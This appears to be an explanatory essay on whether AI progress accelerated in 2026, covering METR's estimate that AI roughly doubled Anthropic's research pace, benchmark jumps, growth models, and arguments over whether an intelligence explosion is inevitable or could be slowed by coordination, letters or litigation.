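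Nobody knows whether longer tasks contain similar flat stretches, or steep ones where the horizon would seem to stall. There are also few long tasks. In 2025 the best systems' horizons were between one and four hours, and METR's original set had only 14 tasks of that length, according to *How to game the METR plot*.

Estimates for any single system are very uncertain. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. METR (2026) also found a mistake in its statistical model, and correcting it lowered the estimates for recent systems by up to 20%. These problems hardly affect the long-term trend, because the horizon has grown by a factor of thousands since 2019. But a twofold error equals more than four months of progress, so one system above the trend line is weak evidence of a jump.

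### ARC-AGI-3

The most dramatic rise in a test score in 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, humans could solve every game, and the best AI systems scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, and ARC Prize verified the result.

Part of that rise came from testing OpenAI's model on a setup adapted for the company's models, where it scored 100%. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The scoring also takes into account how many actions a system needs compared with humans, so a system that solved a task after many wasted actions would get little credit. A system with some understanding of the tasks could therefore have scored near zero.

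A steady rise could explain the remaining change. If a system starts at 1% and its odds of success double every month, its scores over the next eight months are 2%, 4%, 7%, 14%, 24%, 39%, 56% and 72%. This rise is fast but contains no jump, and it is close to what happened on the standard setup. On the previous version of the test, scores rose from 3% in May 2025 to 95.8% in November 2026, which is equivalent to the odds doubling about every two months. The two tests may not be comparable, and the first and last scores alone can't show whether the rise between them was smooth.

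Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also did well, scoring 79% on the standard setup, so the rise is less likely to have depended on a single discovery at one company. It looks more like rapid general improvement through the range of ability where scores on this test rise steeply.

### Open problems in mathematics

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. If the six months are treated as one step, this is a jump of more than 33 years by AI Impacts' method.

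The number of solved problems clearly rose abruptly, but this doesn't show that AI's mathematical ability did. Open problems are those the best mathematicians have failed to solve. Suppose humans have solved every problem up to 100 on a difficulty scale, and AI improves by 10 points a year. At 80, 90 and 100, AI solves no famous open problems. A year later, at 110, it can solve every one between 100 and 110. Its earlier progress didn't show up in the count of solved problems, just as early aeroplanes' gains in speed didn't show up in the record.

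AI's earlier rise from silver to gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad fits this explanation. AI systems can also work on many problems at once, so they can quickly clear a backlog that built up over decades. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the analysis doesn't support the idea that AI had simply become good at finding them.

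A steady rise past the human level is therefore the more likely explanation, but it must have been steep unless the problems are surprisingly similar in difficulty. Mathematicians experienced a sudden change whether or not the rise was steady.

### Did Claude Mythos Preview stand above the trend?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. The company tracked its models with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Its earlier models had improved steadily by about 16 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6, a gain that would have taken about six months at the earlier rate. By AI Impacts' method, that is a jump of about four months.

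Progress seemed to have become 1.9 times as fast if the new trend began with Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. The second figure depends almost entirely on one model. Anthropic also used some of its own internal tests, so its scores aren't directly comparable with public ones. The writer Ramez Naam tried to convert them and got a less impressive result, though at least one older model's score in his chart doesn't match the published figure.

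METR's measurement couldn't establish whether there was a jump. The Decoder reported that METR put the time horizon of an early version at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and if horizons double every 131 days, a model two months later should reach about 16.6 hours. The estimate is therefore compatible with no jump, but the upper end of the interval would put the model about seven months ahead of the trend. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

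Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, returned to the earlier trend. Mythos Preview may have been above the trend because it was unusually large, in which case its result reflects more compute rather than a permanent speedup in progress. Anthropic said that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI. If that is correct, Mythos Preview was a modest jump at most, and self-improvement didn't cause it.

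## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

In April 2026, Anthropic credited human researchers with the gains in Claude Mythos Preview. Seven months later, outside evaluators who had seen the company's internal data concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. This is the most direct measurement so far of AI speeding up its own development, although much of the evidence is secret.

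### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a detailed summary. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

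Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same index on which Mythos Preview had stood out. They compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025:

| | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
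| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier pace, making nearly two years of progress in one year. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 reflects the uncertainty better than the 95% interval, which assumes that the main method is right. A value of 1.1 would mean that progress had barely sped up.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with full access might not have reached a firm conclusion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI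 in 2027* that the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

Secrecy had already affected what the public knew. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

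### Compute, training methods or AI?

A model can improve because its developer used more compute, even without new ideas. But compute that grows by the same percentage every year adds the same amount to progress every year, so it can cause an acceleration only if its growth rate rises. METR checked Anthropic's internal figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

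That leaves better algorithms and training methods, which could come from AI assistance, from hiring, or from a discovery people made without much AI help. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

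The 80% is much less certain than the acceleration itself. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it, and the company's researchers disagree about what caused the acceleration. Of the eleven researchers METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor, according to *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong (dprkay, 2026). Another favoured an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation too.

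The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic's recent speedup may come from getting the benefits of reasoning training later than OpenAI did, rather than from coding agents. OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody attributed that acceleration to coding agents, which were not good enough at the time. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but not until late 2025, so each company has sped up once.

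This would help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes all developers, since most of the earlier period already contains OpenAI's faster progress. It also fits Epoch AI's analysis of four capability measures. On three of them, reasoning models showed a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. The fourth showed no acceleration.

Anthropic's progress has stayed fast for a year, but OpenAI's also stayed fast after 2024, so the sustained pace doesn't settle what caused the acceleration. METR had access to internal data on reinforcement learning, so it could examine this explanation in ways that outsiders can't. Unless Anthropic releases more of the evidence, the public has to rely on METR's word for the cause, though it has good reason to believe that the acceleration happened.

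### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI did double the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. (Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the redacted evidence.)

1. Progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each normally multiplies effective compute by 4 in a year, for a total of 16. Twice the pace means a factor of 256. If compute still contributes only 4, algorithms must contribute 64, which is three times their earlier pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
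2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and ρ is 0, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Making it two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary speed-up is higher, perhaps tenfold.

A tenfold speed-up in this sense is more useful than having ten times as many staff. It is as if every researcher could fit ten working days into one. Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close.

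The second step depends on ρ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ were −0.5, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would take about 42 times as much labour. If it were −1, no amount would be enough, because extra labour could at most double the pace. So if AI caused most of the acceleration, compute is probably a weaker bottleneck than the most pessimistic estimates imply. But anyone who doubts a tenfold speed-up of researchers has reason to think AI caused less of the acceleration than METR guesses.

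### What the companies' figures measure

The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI does with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months. This shows how quickly AI is becoming able to work alone, but not how much faster research is going. If AI did 26% of the work and people did the other 74% at their old speed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. But the 26% figure leaves out the help AI gives with work that people supervise closely.

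Anthropic now proposes that AI companies publish such figures regularly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its compute. Cunningham and colleagues also want to know what share of technical advances AI produces, which would come closer to measuring how much AI speeds up AI research.

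Counts of code are more misleading. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Writing code is only part of the job. If code and everything else matter equally, and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. AI also tends to write longer programs than people do, and people use it to write programs they would otherwise have skipped. If half of the code now written adds nothing, the gain falls to a factor of two.

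People's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up are unreliable too. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but the trial shows how badly people can misjudge their speed.

METR thinks the result of a later version of the trial understates the benefit of AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of the programmers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the trial missed tasks on which AI probably helped most.

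Even an accurate report of speed can exaggerate the value of AI. Suppose a researcher who used to make one chart in an hour now makes ten. The researcher is ten times as fast, but if only two of the charts are useful, the hour's work is at most twice as valuable. METR therefore asked people in its May survey on AI use about the value of their work as well as their speed. It also warned that measures of speed can miss valuable work that was impossible without AI.

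Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, but the research group Redwood Research was doubtful. Its paper *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that, taken literally, this would mean each hour of work with AI, including time spent thinking and in meetings, produced as much as four hours without it. METR's May review of Anthropic's February risk report also criticised an earlier staff survey, finding it too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. The agreement between Cotra's tenfold estimate and the staff's twelvefold one is therefore weak support for either.

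OpenAI's figures mostly show how much its researchers use AI. The Decoder reported that each researcher's output of tokens, the pieces of text that models process, more than doubled with GPT-5.6. From an OpenAI chart, dprkay estimates that a researcher at the 90th percentile of use was using $7,500 worth of tokens a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. But a company could double its use of AI and get only slightly more research done. A more direct sign of progress is that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, by itself from fairly vague instructions.

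### Tests of AI working alone

AI systems still do badly at producing original research without help. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions that human researchers had already investigated in work not yet published. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. A second model with different scaffolding failed in similar ways. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the study's co-authors recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes it harder to reinterpret the results afterwards. But two questions are a very small sample.

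Other tests support the same conclusion. The AI company Prime Intellect asked recent models, including Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to try to improve a training procedure without internet access. The models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but none found a fundamentally new method. METR has also begun to measure when AI agents start to cost more than human researchers for the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls the early results underwhelming, although the results don't cover the newest models.

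All of this is consistent with METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers had seen "signs of life". AI can speed up research without coming up with the ideas. For example, if engineering takes 70% of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole job takes 37% as long, so research goes 2.7 times as fast.

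The tests are harder to reconcile with a tenfold speed-up. In this example, even if AI did the engineering instantly, research would be only 3.3 times as fast, because the other 30% of the job would take as long as before. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would also have to speed up choosing ideas and interpreting results, or make those steps matter less by letting researchers try far more things. The public tests suggest that models from the middle of 2026 were not good enough for that, though Anthropic's unreleased models may be.

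### Short tasks inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that AI is much less capable in real research than its test scores suggest. He compares forecasts extrapolated from METR's time-horizon tests with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own work. According to the forecasts, the best models in September should have been able to complete tasks that take a person 26.7 hours, with an 80% chance of success. The companies' data put the figure at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. When the same models are compared, the gap is smaller but still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

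Ability can be low and still improve fast. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, which is more direct evidence against a rapid acceleration.

Critics have replied that some of the tasks in the company data may be impossible, which could make an 80% threshold much harder to reach. If 15% of tasks fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as missing information, the model must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If 21% are impossible, no model can reach 80%. Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam's essay can't test METR's finding directly because it uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures.

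METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and says that the link to broader ability is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between "narrow" and "broad" capabilities for this reason. AI could quickly get better at optimising whatever AI researchers measure without improving as much at other valuable work. This could still speed up AI research, but only to the extent that research consists of such tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

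### A faster pace that doesn't sustain itself

An acceleration caused by AI can still depend on a growing supply of people and compute. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether AI progress could now keep accelerating without that growth. In their model, better AI makes research more productive, but progress also makes further improvements harder to find. They calculate that acceleration sustains itself if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Since coding agents appeared, each point has raised it by about 9%.

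A simplified version of the model shows what a figure below the threshold means. In this version, each point of progress makes the next one 15% harder to find, and the number of researchers grows just fast enough to keep progress at ten points a year without AI.

| Gain in productivity per point | Eventual pace if the staff keeps growing | Pace if the staff stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 points a year | falls |
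| 5% | 15 points a year | falls |
| 9% | 26 points a year | falls |
| 12% | 53 points a year | falls |
| 15% | keeps rising | stays the same |
| More than 15% | keeps rising | keeps rising |

At 9%, AI eventually makes progress 2.6 times as fast, so a doubling like the one METR found can happen without a self-sustaining loop. But if the staff stopped growing, each point would take about 5.5% longer than the last, and the pace would halve after 13 points.

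The 9% estimate is uncertain. It rests on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, so it would be too high if they exaggerate. It is also an average over a period in which the figure was rising, so the current value may be higher. Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. About half of the runs in Tadepalli's simulations led to an explosion, which also suggests that AI research is close to the threshold for one.

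### A jump or a change of slope?

Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's internal models have kept improving at the faster pace, which rules out a one-time jump in ability with Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace. From the public models alone, one could still argue for such a jump. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The trend may have both jumped and become steeper. When dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview, the data fitted well, and the later trend was still 1.6 times as steep as the earlier one. Allowing ten weeks for the new model to affect research raised this ratio to 1.7. These are informal fits to a few points, but they show that the trend steepens even when the jump is included.

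Newer results also fit the steeper trend. On 4 December, Anthropic revealed that an internal model had scored 186.3 on its index. Its best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, had scored 179.4 (Lifland, 2026, *Seth Lifland's Shortform*). The difference is roughly three months of progress at the recent rate of about 29 points a year, or five months at the earlier rate of about 16. One commenter on Lifland's post calls the new score "on-trend".

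The index could still be misleading, since Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on many of its tests. The internal model's score comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which also presents pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on such tests, but it can't replace the index because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which may have produced much of the recent progress.

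The best reading of the data is a change of slope, perhaps with a jump of a few months at Mythos Preview. Two years of progress in one year is a large acceleration, but not an intelligence explosion. A year of data can't show whether the slope changed once or is still getting steeper. It would change once if the cause was the late arrival of reasoning training, and repeatedly if the cause was a strengthening feedback loop. Dprkay suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice its old pace only recently, which would mean the acceleration is still under way.

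## Whether an intelligence explosion is inevitable

AI has probably helped double the pace of progress at Anthropic, but an intelligence explosion doesn't have to follow. AI could take over AI research without speeding it up enough to cause an explosion, because ideas get harder to find or compute runs short. People could also decide to hand the research over to AI slowly, or not at all. Those who argue that an explosion is inevitable often address only one of these possibilities.

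Good skips over both when he moves from what an ultraintelligent machine "could" do to what "would" happen. His "unquestionably" doesn't follow, because the gains might shrink too quickly or the machine's ability might go unused.

### Chalmers's version of the argument

Chalmers distinguishes human-level AI from "AI+", which is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++", which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

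1. People will build human-level AI before long.
2. Once they have built it, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. The world will therefore have AI++ before too long.

"Before long" here means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. So the conclusion could be true even if the last two steps took fifty years, which would be far too slow for an intelligence explosion.

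Chalmers attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to every step. A defeater, such as a war or a ban, is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. He kept the definition narrow because the conclusion would be trivially true if a defeater were anything that could prevent superintelligence. Diminishing returns are not a defeater, so the argument has to rule them out.

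One argument for the first premise is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it faster. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years. Now that AI systems are solving famous open problems in mathematics, the premise is much easier to accept.

The second premise requires a method that people can improve. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that doing it better doesn't produce geniuses. Machine learning is different because developers can improve the algorithms, data and chips, and have done so for years.

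The third premise is the hardest to defend. It depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% more intelligent than itself. What happens over 100 generations depends on whether later gains are as large:

| Gain in each generation | Intelligence after 100 generations, compared with the first machine |
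|---|---|
| Always 10% | 14,000 times |
| Shrinks by a hundredth each time (10%, 9.9%, 9.8%, …) | 460 times |
| Shrinks by a tenth each time (10%, 9%, 8.1%, …) | 2.7 times |

The thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine, and only until that kind reaches superintelligence. The table shows that it doesn't have to hold exactly, but a moderate decline in the gains is enough to stop the process early.

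Chalmers accepts that diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this type. His main evidence against them is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He suggests that a relatively small advantage in design ability allowed Turing to invent a computer, while the average person invented nothing important.

An intelligence explosion might also improve some abilities much more than others. AI could become much better at programming, and so at improving itself, without getting much better at making peace or giving wise advice. Chalmers expects that enough abilities would improve together for an explosion to be interesting, but he regards this as an open question.

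### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the Turing example can't support such a general claim. It comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about returns after many rounds of improvement. Using it this way also confuses intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they couldn't have designed a computer.

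These criticisms are right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with very little support. Thorstad also gives five general reasons to doubt that AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people:

- Such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find.
- A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process.
- Energy, money and the laws of physics impose limits.
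- Huge increases in computing power have brought only modest increases in intelligence.

The growth models in earlier sections already assume that ideas get harder to find, as Thorstad notes of two such models. The outcome depends on whether the number of researchers grows quickly enough to compensate. Thorstad's own example of computer chips suggests that it could. From 1971 to 2014, the research effort needed to keep chips doubling every two years rose 18-fold. Effort therefore doubled just over four times while the chips doubled about 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of effort. This puts the returns to research at roughly 5, far above the threshold of 1.

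Thorstad uses the same history to criticize a model in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which an AI's intelligence doubles after 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. Bostrom wrongly assumed that past progress had needed only a constant research effort. But correcting the model for the 18-fold rise in effort only lowers its growth exponent from 2 to about 1.8, so intelligence still becomes infinite in a finite time.

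This calculation treats better chips as more intelligent machines, an assumption Thorstad rejects in his last objection. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Exponential growth in computing power has also brought only linear gains in chess ratings and several other measures of performance.

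But this objection depends on the scale, since chess ratings are logarithmic. Chalmers had already warned that his argument works on some scales of intelligence and fails on others. Better chips would also increase the number of AI researchers, even if none became more intelligent, and the objection doesn't account for this. An explosion in the amount of research therefore doesn't depend on the proportionality thesis.

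Bottlenecks and physical limits are stronger objections, but they mostly restrict how far an explosion could go. If nine-tenths of a process became instantaneous and the rest couldn't speed up, the whole process would become ten times as fast. That would rule out the growth Thorstad is arguing against but still allow ten years of progress in one year.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, reaches a similar limit by modeling experiments. In the model, a more intelligent researcher wastes less time on bad ideas, but each test takes just as long. A researcher who always picks the best idea can be at most ten times as fast as one who picks it a tenth of the time and otherwise picks at random. Luuk expects the time tests take to slow laboratory and factory work more than purely digital work, which includes most AI research.

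The demand for extraordinary evidence was reasonable, and some evidence has since appeared. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, November 2025) stated that there had been no case of sustained self-improvement. METR's assessment of Anthropic came a year later, but nobody has yet observed a self-improvement loop that keeps accelerating without more staff or compute.

Thorstad is therefore right that the philosophical arguments don't establish growth over many orders of magnitude. His objections are much weaker against the more modest claim that years of progress could fit into months. Whether that would happen depends on the returns to research, and the measured returns are close enough to the threshold that either outcome is plausible.

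### Would somebody build it anyway?

Even if AI could cause an intelligence explosion, somebody would have to let it do the research. The most general argument that somebody will is Bostrom's *technological completion conjecture*, also from *Superintelligence*. The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology could possibly give them.

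Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't make an intelligence explosion inevitable, because an explosion requires rapid progress and the conjecture doesn't specify a timescale. If people reached superintelligence after fifty years of steady work, the conjecture would hold without any explosion. Bostrom himself concluded that people should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones.

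Competition is a better reason to expect rapid AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that everyone may be safer if all companies slow down, but any company or country that does so alone risks defeat. The financial stakes are high, since roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. American companies and officials also fear that slowing down would let China take the lead.

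The fear that a foreign power will be the first to build an AI capable of starting an intelligence explosion is older than today's AI industry. When Chalmers discussed the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would probably not try to prevent it, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power built such an AI first.

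Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, go further and argue that people have little control over technology. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it. Their main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at almost the same time. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way to make aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

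These examples show that a single inventor rarely matters, but they don't show that a society can't hold a technology back, because nobody was trying to stop aluminium or the telephone. A list of inventions also leaves out technologies that people chose not to develop.

Barnett and colleagues also point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish developed irrigation, money and bureaucracy independently. But having an idea doesn't determine how people use it. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on small figurines but never built carts, partly because they had no animals to pull them.

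The three run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and they end their essay by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". They benefit if people believe resistance is pointless. This is a reason to check their examples carefully, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

Luke Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that people can still influence which technologies come first. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that the argument for inevitability ignores how humanity's ability to coordinate might change. He admits that humanity is not very coordinated now, but says a better coordinated civilisation could choose its path.

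Barnett and colleagues accept that delay and regulation may be possible. This is a large concession, because spreading the same progress over decades would prevent an intelligence explosion. But if chips and unused ideas piled up in the meantime, progress might be even more abrupt once the delay ended.

### Cloning and nuclear power

Human cloning is the clearest case of a technology that people have held back. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996 and monkeys in 2018, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. Dozens of countries have banned human cloning, and many people find it repugnant. It would also be dangerous for the child, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs.

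Barnett and colleagues call cloning a genuine counterexample, but add that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. A country that bans cloning therefore loses almost nothing if its rivals allow it, whereas a company that stops using AI for research could fall behind within months.

Nuclear power offered larger and quicker benefits, and countries made very different choices about it. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear reactors and the United States about a fifth, although both have had the technology for decades. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that societies develop technology in roughly the same way whatever they choose.

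But choice was only part of the reason in the United States. Construction costs had soared and demand for electricity had slowed before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 turned more people against reactors. Utilities could also burn coal or gas instead. Barnett and colleagues therefore argue that the real test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons.

Even that example is mixed. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though many more could have built them, and South Africa dismantled the ones it had built. Treaties, pressure from allies and the difficulty of obtaining fissile material slowed their spread. But none of this stopped the first country from building a bomb, and one successful developer might be enough for an intelligence explosion.

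AI research is harder to restrain than cloning or nuclear power because it has no close substitute and its benefits come quickly. But restraint may still be possible, because only a few companies lead the field, they need enormous data centres, and whoever wins the race may also be in danger.

### Is it really a race?

That last point is central to Katja Grace's 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Grace argued that people concerned about AI had dismissed slowing it down without serious thought. She listed valuable technologies that people had restrained, including human genetic engineering and several kinds of medical research. She also argued that AI may not be an arms race, because there is little point in winning if it is likely to kill you.

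A simple example shows how much this matters. Two companies compete for a market worth 100. If they both race or both slow down, they share it equally. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. But racing can cause a disaster that leaves both with nothing. With the smaller danger, the chance of disaster is 20% if one company races and 30% if both do. With the greater danger, the chances are 50% and 60%. The table shows what a company gains on average.

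| | Smaller danger | Greater danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 50 | 50 |
| It races, its rival slows down | 64 | 40 |
| It slows down, its rival races | 16 | 10 |
| Both race | 35 | 20 |

If the danger is smaller, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement to slow down would need penalties to hold. If the danger is greater, a company does better by slowing down if it expects its rival to do the same, and by racing if it expects its rival to race. An agreement would then hold as long as each company was confident that the other was keeping it. Without that trust, two companies that both wanted to slow down could end up racing.

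Whether a company races depends on how dangerous it thinks racing is, and companies may disagree about this. A company that thinks the danger is small will race even if it is mistaken.

### The employees' letter

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026, warns that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Its main concern is that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow down together. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

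More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter within a week, according to Willison (2026). They included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both companies endorsed the letter. By a rough early count, about 10% of Anthropic's staff and 3% of OpenAI's had signed.

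The letter asks for the option to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, criticised the letter for understating the danger. Still, many of the people who would have to carry out an intelligence explosion evidently think it could be avoided, or at least slowed, but not by their own companies acting alone.

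Governments have already restrained AI companies in smaller ways. Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). These measures show that a government can hold back leading companies' newest products in the middle of a race, but because they applied to finished models, they don't show that it could stop the research behind them.

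### The lawsuit

Four nonprofit groups are trying to stop the research in court. On 12 November 2026 they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco under a California law against unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) notes that recursive self-improvement is one of five practices the plaintiffs call unlawful.

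Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the defendant companies' own warnings, including that AI may soon begin to improve itself in a runaway process. The plaintiffs want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they also want it to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems.

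An order granting all of this would directly block the feedback loop at five of the leading developers, but it wouldn't bind developers in China. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was filed, and the suit is a very ambitious use of a consumer protection law. It is therefore better evidence that people are trying to prevent an explosion than that they will succeed.

### Certain, likely or hard to stop

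Someone who calls an intelligence explosion inevitable may mean that it is certain, that it is likely unless people act to prevent it, or only that it would be hard to stop.

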